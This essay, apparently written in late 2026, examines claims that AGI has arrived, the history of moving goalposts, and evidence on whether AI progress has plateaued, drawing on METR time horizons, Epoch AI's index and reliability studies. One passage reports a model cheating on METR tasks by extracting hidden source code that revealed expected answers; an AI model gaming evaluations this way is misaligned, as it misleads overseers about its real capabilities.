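Chess is the classic example. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that chess programs able to beat everyone would have to be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in a New York Times story, which ran in Spokane's The Spokesman-Review as *Deep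 Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. His test was now music and literature. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a rematch the next year.

Hofstadter had made a clear prediction, and it was wrong. He could either call Deep Blue generally intelligent or stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Davis gives good grounds for the second choice. Deep Blue could not answer questions such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Chess had been a bad test, and Hofstadter admitted that he had misjudged it. But he based his new criterion on the same kind of intuition that had misled him about chess.

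Other critics dismissed Deep Blue for a worse reason, that it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) agreed that the machine was not intelligent, but his reason was that it was so narrow. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into smaller steps that are not intelligent, and that this must be true of the brain's neurons as well. If knowing how a system works were enough to disqualify it, nothing could qualify. He and Hofstadter both compared playing chess to flying, but for opposite purposes. Hofstadter said that a machine can play chess without deep thought, just as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies.

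The philosopher John Searle did not have to revise his view, because he considered chess trivial and thought human intelligence required consciousness. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, called what Deep Blue did thinking. Treating Hofstadter's 1979 prediction and Searle's 1996 comments as a single view held by "the sceptics" makes it look as if the goalposts moved, but neither man moved them. The accusation of moving the goalposts only makes sense against a person or organisation that had accepted the earlier standard.

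### Three checks

One way to tell whether a harder test is a moved goalpost is to check whether people wrote down their standard before they saw the result. Anyone who sets the standard afterward can choose one that gives the answer they want.

It also matters whether they had called the old test sufficient or only necessary. Passing the eye test is necessary for a driving licence but not sufficient, so it is fair to require a road test as well. Hofstadter had treated mastery of chess as sufficient, so he had a claim to retract.

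The last check is whether people would meet the new standard. If AGI means matching humans, a standard that nearly all adults fail measures something other than AGI.

A standard can pass all three checks and still be poor, for instance because it is too low. The checks show only whether somebody changed the rules to suit the result.

### "AGI has arrived"

Greg Brockman ended OpenAI's briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Axios reported that he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

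Brockman gave his personal view and did not show that Astra met the written standard in OpenAI's Charter. The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

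Brockman's statement also had fewer consequences for OpenAI than it would have had a few months earlier. Until April 2026, a verified declaration of AGI would have affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) explains that the two companies then replaced that trigger with fixed dates, 2030 for the end of the payments and 2032 for the end of Microsoft's licence. The change doesn't make Brockman wrong, but the agreement no longer requires anyone to check his claim.

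Huang wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived. He had declared this twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The more recent time, on a podcast in March, he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention that standard, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that whether Astra could meet it was "a hypothetical". Huxiu reports that a San Francisco shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave too freely. The shop opened before Astra's release, so its losses aren't evidence about Astra, but they suggest how far earlier systems were from Huang's standard.

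A $1 billion company was an oddly high standard, because almost everyone would fail it. Huang dropped it without setting another. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He clearly does, since Huang's post also gave the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra. That incentive is a good reason to ask for the standard in writing, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Companies can also choose the more favourable of two scores. OpenAI's launch post featured Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, although Astra's best score under ARC Prize's standard harness was 62.7%. Constantin (2026) made this difference the headline of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Both scores are real, and ARC Prize treats them as measures of different things. Still, a company that sees both scores before choosing which to advertise has an easier task than one that must choose beforehand.

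ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI holds up better. When it launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so it was not changing its standard when it repeated this in September. Its definition of AGI is harder to defend, because it requires a system to acquire "any skill a human can". If this covers every skill that some human can learn, no single person would qualify. ARC Prize also encouraged people to think that a perfect score would mean AGI, by advertising that humans score 100% and presenting the results as proof that AGI had not arrived.

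### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the research and advisory firm Forrester. He also pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage's announcement of the bet, divides the tasks into three levels.

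| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

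If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide. They will consider whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI doesn't fail a task just because nobody has tried it. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

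At these odds, someone in Brundage's position who was betting only for money would need to be about 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000). But both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so they are mainly risking their reputations. The Metaculus forecasting page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025, long before Astra.

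In early December 2026 the bet was still open, with almost 13 months to go. That September, Marcus had called Astra impressive but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. gleem reproduces his comments in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. They are one bettor's assessment, and the lack of known successes may be partly because nobody has run proper trials.

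Astra has come close to at least two of the tasks. It learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though these are small puzzles and the bet covers almost any video game. It also formalised and verified a stronger internal OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Under the bet's clarified terms, though, a system must formalise 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. To win, Brundage needs at least two successes from the hardest level, even if AI completes all six other tasks.

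Marcus published this standard 20 months before Astra, so he did not invent it in response. But he and Brundage agreed only that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. They did not say that failure would show a lack of it, so the list is better suited to supporting a claim of AGI than to rejecting one. People would fail it too, since by the announcement's own levels an ordinary adult could manage four tasks and a lawyer who also programs could manage six. The levels are easy to mix up, and Roytburg's article does so by listing writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay among the things a well-educated adult can do.

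Forrester therefore has a point when it accuses critics of moving AGI "out toward superintelligence". It notes that Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and says he then shifted the debate to the ten tasks. The tasks are older than that definition, which dates from 2025, but both standards had been published by September and Marcus cited the harder one. He didn't need the harder one, because a model with frozen weights also fails the memory part of the Hendrycks definition.

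One clarification to the terms of the bet made the obituary task harder by requiring obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, which most ordinary adults could not write. Another made the mathematics task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns.

Forrester says that AGI has arrived but is "barely competent". It published its criteria in advance, in August 2025, so they weren't written to fit Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. But its first stage requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with "general" or "autonomously". Even by these criteria, Forrester thinks that Astra barely passes on learning, because what it learns disappears after each run, and calls collaboration "the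 thin leg". Few people would fail Forrester's standard, but it is so low that a system can meet it without coming close to matching humans.

### The case in *Nature*

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. According to a university article by Johnson, they define general intelligence as ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). They say it doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these.

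They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges trying to tell a machine from a person by text took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. They conclude that models meet the first two tiers and that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

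They argue largely by asking whether humans would pass. When critics object that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. When the objection is that models have no body, they point to Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. These replies work against anyone who demands perfection, but less well against someone who points to an ability that almost every adult has, such as remembering last week's work.

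Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and his colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that others have since weakened it to good scores on benchmarks. They cite a comparison in which models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin and people withheld judgment.

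That finding is a useful warning against inferring too much from matching answers. The history is less clear-cut, because Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about what a system can do, so definitions based on performance are as old as the term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's proofs of open mathematical problems as fast searching and recombining of existing techniques. That reasonably described some early results, but OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a few months later makes AI mathematics much harder to dismiss in this way.

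Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026) makes a more radical objection. People designed language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, which he thinks explains the models' behaviour without assuming intelligence. To establish AGI, he writes, we would need evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does. This turns the AI effect into a rule, and McDermott's answer from 1997 applies to it. Vannacci exempts humans because the concept of intelligence comes from them. Without that exemption, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

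*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This is probably the most important reply, because the two sides agree more than they seem to. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had already argued that generality was the key property and that models had it, just as the ENIAC of 1945 was a general-purpose computer despite being slow. That is right if "general" means only "not narrow", and Deep Blue's critics would then have to accept that language models have overcome its main weakness. But most current definitions of AGI also require a system to match people.

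Todd gives a reason to keep human-level ability as the standard for AGI, whatever the term originally meant. A system that can do almost everything people can would add to the supply of workers, while a narrower one remains a tool that makes existing workers more productive, so the economic effects could be completely different. He worries that if people call today's models AGI and see little change, they will be unprepared for systems that do reach the human level.

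*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes AGI as a contested concept whose rival users know it is contested and use that to their advantage. Huxiu goes further and argues that the dispute itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because a real breakthrough would have ended it. The history of chess suggests that a breakthrough doesn't have to end the dispute, since everyone could see that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov and people still disagreed about whether it could think. Requiring universal agreement would also mean that one persistent critic could prevent any system from ever counting as AGI.

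### Tests that follow the gap

ARC Prize openly changes its tests. It says that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to advance as models do. This is a good defence, because a fixed test that models have passed can't be used to find out what they still lack. Test-makers have to look for other tasks that people can do and models can't. Those who work this way can also be proved wrong, as ARC Prize was when Astra needed fewer moves than people.

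The drawback of building a test from tasks that models fail is that it will always show a gap until those tasks run out. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of task that ordinary people can do, and models fail at 2,000 of them in one year, 200 the next and 20 the year after. If the test-makers find 20 failures each year and build a new test from them, the best model will score near zero on each new test. The measured gap will look the same every year, even though the number of tasks that models fail has fallen by a factor of 100.

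Test-makers could correct for this by reporting how hard they had to search, for example that they discarded nine out of ten ideas because models could already do them. Readers can't learn this from the starting score. How long each test lasts is a rougher guide. AI took about five years to pass 85% on the first ARC-AGI test, at most 15 months on the second and a little over five months on the third. A shrinking gap would produce this pattern, but so would companies putting more effort into each new test.

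The fourth version, which is supposed to test invention, may be too hard for most people. ARC Prize could find out by giving the test to ordinary people again and publishing their scores before any model's. If most of them fail, the test may still be valuable, but failing it wouldn't show that a model falls short of humans.

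## Whether progress has levelled off

Test-makers build new benchmarks from the tasks that models fail, so a low score on a new test doesn't show that models have stopped improving. A plateau is a lasting slowdown in improvement, and researchers have to compare several generations of models to find one. The signs of a plateau depend on what they measure.

### Signs of a plateau

Loss falls more and more slowly as models grow, even when training goes to plan. A plateau in loss would therefore mean that large training runs kept ending with loss well above what the developer's scaling law predicted. Companies don't publish these figures for their frontier models, so outsiders can't check whether this is happening.

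If progress levelled off, new models would score about the same as earlier ones on many tests at once, while still well below the maximum. Each doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete would take longer than the last. The share of real work assignments that models finish without help would stop rising.

A flat line on one test shows none of these things, because the models may have reached the test's ceiling or faulty questions may be holding their scores down. One of the four measures can also improve while another stays the same. For example, better software around a model can let it complete longer tasks without changing its loss.

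To show that progress is slowing, we need a scale on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but a small gain in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. If he is right, it is much easier to show that models are still improving than to show how fast, and claims of exponential growth have the same problem as claims of a plateau.

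### Claims of a wall, 2022 to 2025

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that neural networks would stay unreliable unless developers combined them with systems that manipulate symbols. The essay soon proved wrong as a forecast of ability, since Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU that month and GPT-4 scored 86.4% a year later. Its claim about reliability has held up better, because the best models still make elementary mistakes. Marcus could also fairly say that a language model whose proofs a symbolic program checks is the kind of hybrid he recommended, but that would make the essay advice about what to add rather than a claim that progress has a limit.

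The reports of late 2024 were about pretraining. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported Ilya Sutskever's view that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest advance for its size. The reports were largely right about pretraining at the time, but they did not hold for AI in general. Within weeks of them, OpenAI had announced o3, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

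GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reported the model's time horizon, a measure of how long a task it can handle. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes, and an 80% chance on tasks that take them 25 minutes. One commenter called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress in which the 80% time horizon would reach four hours by the end of the year.

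The commenter had a good case against AI 2027, but the same figures aren't evidence of a plateau. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes less than four months after OpenAI's o3 reached 92. That is one doubling every six and a half months, close to the average rate since 2019. GPT-5 fell short of people's expectations but stayed on the trend. It also used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, so we can't tell from its reception what more pretraining would do.

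Chollet made the narrowest of these claims in late 2025, when he said that pretraining had plateaued on true generalization, by which he meant inferring rules, exploring unfamiliar environments and learning new skills efficiently. Later models have done all three in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but they also used reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so their scores don't refute his claim about pretraining. OpenAI credits pretraining with part of Astra's ability, which is some evidence against his claim but not conclusive.

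### METR's time horizons

The time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced them as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work on more than a hundred tasks that a program can score. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of their successful attempts. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

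p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a task takes people, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. GPT-5's time horizons of 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% imply a k of about 0.8. The curve then gives it an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

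The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
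| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks twice in 2026, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Ziegler and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and found almost the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. Growth has been faster in recent years. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months.

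The method was meant to avoid the ceiling of an ordinary test, but it needs tasks that the best models fail, and METR was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set nearly saturated. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent rate, so a plateau lasting several months could easily have gone unnoticed. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR had warned readers on Twitter to take the noise in this estimate seriously. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

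In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update estimates that Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the exact length is uncertain.

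Even forecasters who expected fast growth guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she had expected the best horizon to be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Astra reached about 40 hours in September, if one counts a working week as 40 hours and accepts the new set of tasks as a fair continuation of the old.

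How far to trust the trend depends partly on whether the human times are accurate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since one plausible kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A bias that grows with task length could still distort the doubling time, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

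Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look too fast while horizons were passing through that range. It can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already longer than 30 minutes.

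*WeirdML time horizons*, an independent check, also found steady growth. It applied the method to a different set of machine-learning problems and found that horizons doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026. Language models guessed how long the problems would take humans, so the horizons themselves mean little, but errors in those guesses affect the trend less.

None of this rules out a later plateau. The start of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and METR points out that curves fitted only to that early part give wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The data show only that progress hadn't begun to level off by the autumn of 2026.

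### The trend on Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. Its two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, are 20 points and 14 months apart. In November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5 and higher than the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models. Progress on the index was therefore slightly faster after GPT-5 than before it. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a 24-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to about 92%.

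Small differences on the index mean less, because a model's listed score can change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but by October Epoch AI listed it at 166. That two-point change is more than a month of progress at the recent rate. A model can also set a record overall without leading in every field. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

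*METR Time Horizons* notes that growth on the index, like growth in the horizons, roughly doubled in early 2024. But both measures rely mostly on tasks that a program can score, so their agreement is poor evidence about work that can't be scored this way.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in mathematics have no ceiling and no answer key that could leak. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions,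 the Dirichlet L-functions.

Astra's score on FrontierMath was nearly perfect, so the test could show little further improvement in later models. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem are both well beyond anything on that test. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so it is very hard to believe that AI's mathematical ability had levelled off in 2024 or 2025.

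Records can't measure the speed of progress, because the best result so far can only stay the same or improve. They also reflect the people involved. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". And a proof in Lean is about the purest example of work that a machine can check. A model could excel at such work and still do badly at an ordinary office job.

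### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested whether progress has levelled off by trying to automate its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt. The researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Fable 5.1 and Astra led with an average of 65%.

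In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

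GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, but graders scoring by hand gave one 65% and the other 82%. This is the most direct evidence that high benchmark scores exaggerate how close models are to replacing researchers.

But it is weak evidence of a plateau. The best average rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds in the autumn, although AI passed no tasks in February or November. The average is a better guide to whether models are still improving, while the number of tasks passed matters more to someone who needs finished work. Neither measure is precise, because there were only 11 tasks and the standard was a small organisation's taste.

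A pilot experiment also found continued improvement on a practical task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A few months of model development had made them about 1.8 times as fast, at least on a task whose result can be timed.

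### Nine minutes at Google

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks the famous AI charts are badly misleading about real work. In November OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a study of how its own researchers use AI agents, and Google has released similar figures. According to Faisal, Naam used these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For the same models, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart and Epoch AI's index were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also found that the gap was growing, because the 80% task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

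Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from testers with little background in a project, whereas an OpenAI engineer may need 16 minutes for a job that would take an outsider half a day. METR acknowledges this, and adds that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for office jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that many people who share the chart use it that way.

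The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters. Suppose an agent can't do 15% of tasks, whatever their length, because it lacks access to some system, for example. It would then need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would stay short however capable it became. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

At lower success rates, OpenAI's data show fast growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports what share of tasks agents completed without human help:

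| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at the same success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. The exact rate of growth is uncertain, because OpenAI estimated the human times and the researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, but this doesn't look like a plateau.

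In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology, and doesn't claim that progress has levelled off. He doubts that AI will improve itself at an ever-increasing speed, and calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One can accept all his numbers and still think that scaling with new methods will reach AGI, only later than one would predict from the steepest curves, although people sometimes cite him as a sceptic of progress in general.

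### Right once and right every time

An assistant that occasionally fails at easy tasks is harder to work around than one that fails at hard tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models for failures on easy tasks, using 544 questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one model had failed it.

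Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that four answers to each of the four questions, 16 in all, are correct. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for a family is the product of these chances for its four questions. With five right answers out of six, the chance is 5/15, or one third. A model that makes a single mistake in 24 answers is therefore right 96% of the time but gets only 33% for that family.

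The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. It beat the roughly 70% (0.978¹⁶) expected from random mistakes because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only on some tries.

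People would not get perfect scores on this test either. On the original questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual raters working with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time. Nobody measured how often a person gets all 16 right, but someone who was right 91% of the time, with mistakes at random, would do so only about 22% of the time. The results therefore don't show that the best models are less reliable than people, though they do show that models make different kinds of mistakes. People made the most mistakes in mathematics and logic, while 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture.

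That pattern matters for scaling inference compute. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical questions and by only 3 on vision. More reasoning is little help when a model has misread an image, for example by miscounting the mugs in it.

Newer models have still improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the vision questions under the strict rule, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, scored 90.2%. Claude Fable went from 49.7% to 73.7% on the whole test between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Some of this may come from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, since they used only ones that earlier models had failed. But Fable 5.1 was not among those models, and Fable 5.2 still did far better than it. Reliability on easy tasks lags behind the best performance on hard ones,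 but it was rising quickly in late 2026.

### Answers that can be checked

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect rapid improvement to continue, so their claim is about which tasks AI improves at. If they are right, AI could keep improving at proving theorems while levelling off at choosing a research question or managing people. It would then fall short of AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it.

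There is good reason to expect such a difference, because reinforcement learning needs rewards. A program can check a proof or a piece of code thousands of times an hour, but nobody can check in an hour whether a new research direction was worth choosing. METR (2026) limits its claim accordingly in its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, calling the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

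In its November update, METR tested models directly on work that is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. Together with Epoch AI's graded tasks, these results are fairly strong evidence that models are now much better at checkable work than at work that is hard to check.

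It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because that depends on how fast models improve at open-ended work, which few people have measured. The available evidence suggests improvement from a low level. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR's graders had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Lewis's problem applies here too. We can't compare a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" with four doublings of a time horizon, so "growing" may not have a definite meaning.

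Checkability also can't be the whole explanation. Counting mugs in a photograph has a definite answer, which developers could easily use as a reward, yet most of the best models' mistakes on easy questions involve this kind of counting. EconoTimes reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Programmers can test such code, while monitoring a training run takes some judgment, so checkability alone would predict the opposite order. The serving code may involve longer tasks or require more knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

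Finding out whether open-ended ability is levelling off would require the same people to grade the same tasks for successive generations of models, without knowing which model did the work. METR's graders have about a year of results on one task, and Epoch AI's have two rounds from one autumn. Both records are far too short to establish a plateau or rule one out.

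## How much capability comes from tools, memory and software around the model

A developer can raise a model's score on a long task by improving the software around it, such as its tools and memory, without changing its weights. If such gains are large, AI systems could keep improving for a while even if the models levelled off, but people may also be crediting models with progress that came from the software.

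### What a harness can add

More inference compute lets a model solve a problem in stages, because each step it writes becomes part of the text it works from.

On a long task, the harness controls what the model sees at each step. It can return the model's earlier reasoning or let the model keep notes in a file. When the context window fills up, the harness can replace older text with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary may omit a detail that matters later. With Astra, OpenAI therefore introduced an option in Codex, its coding product, that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context windows.

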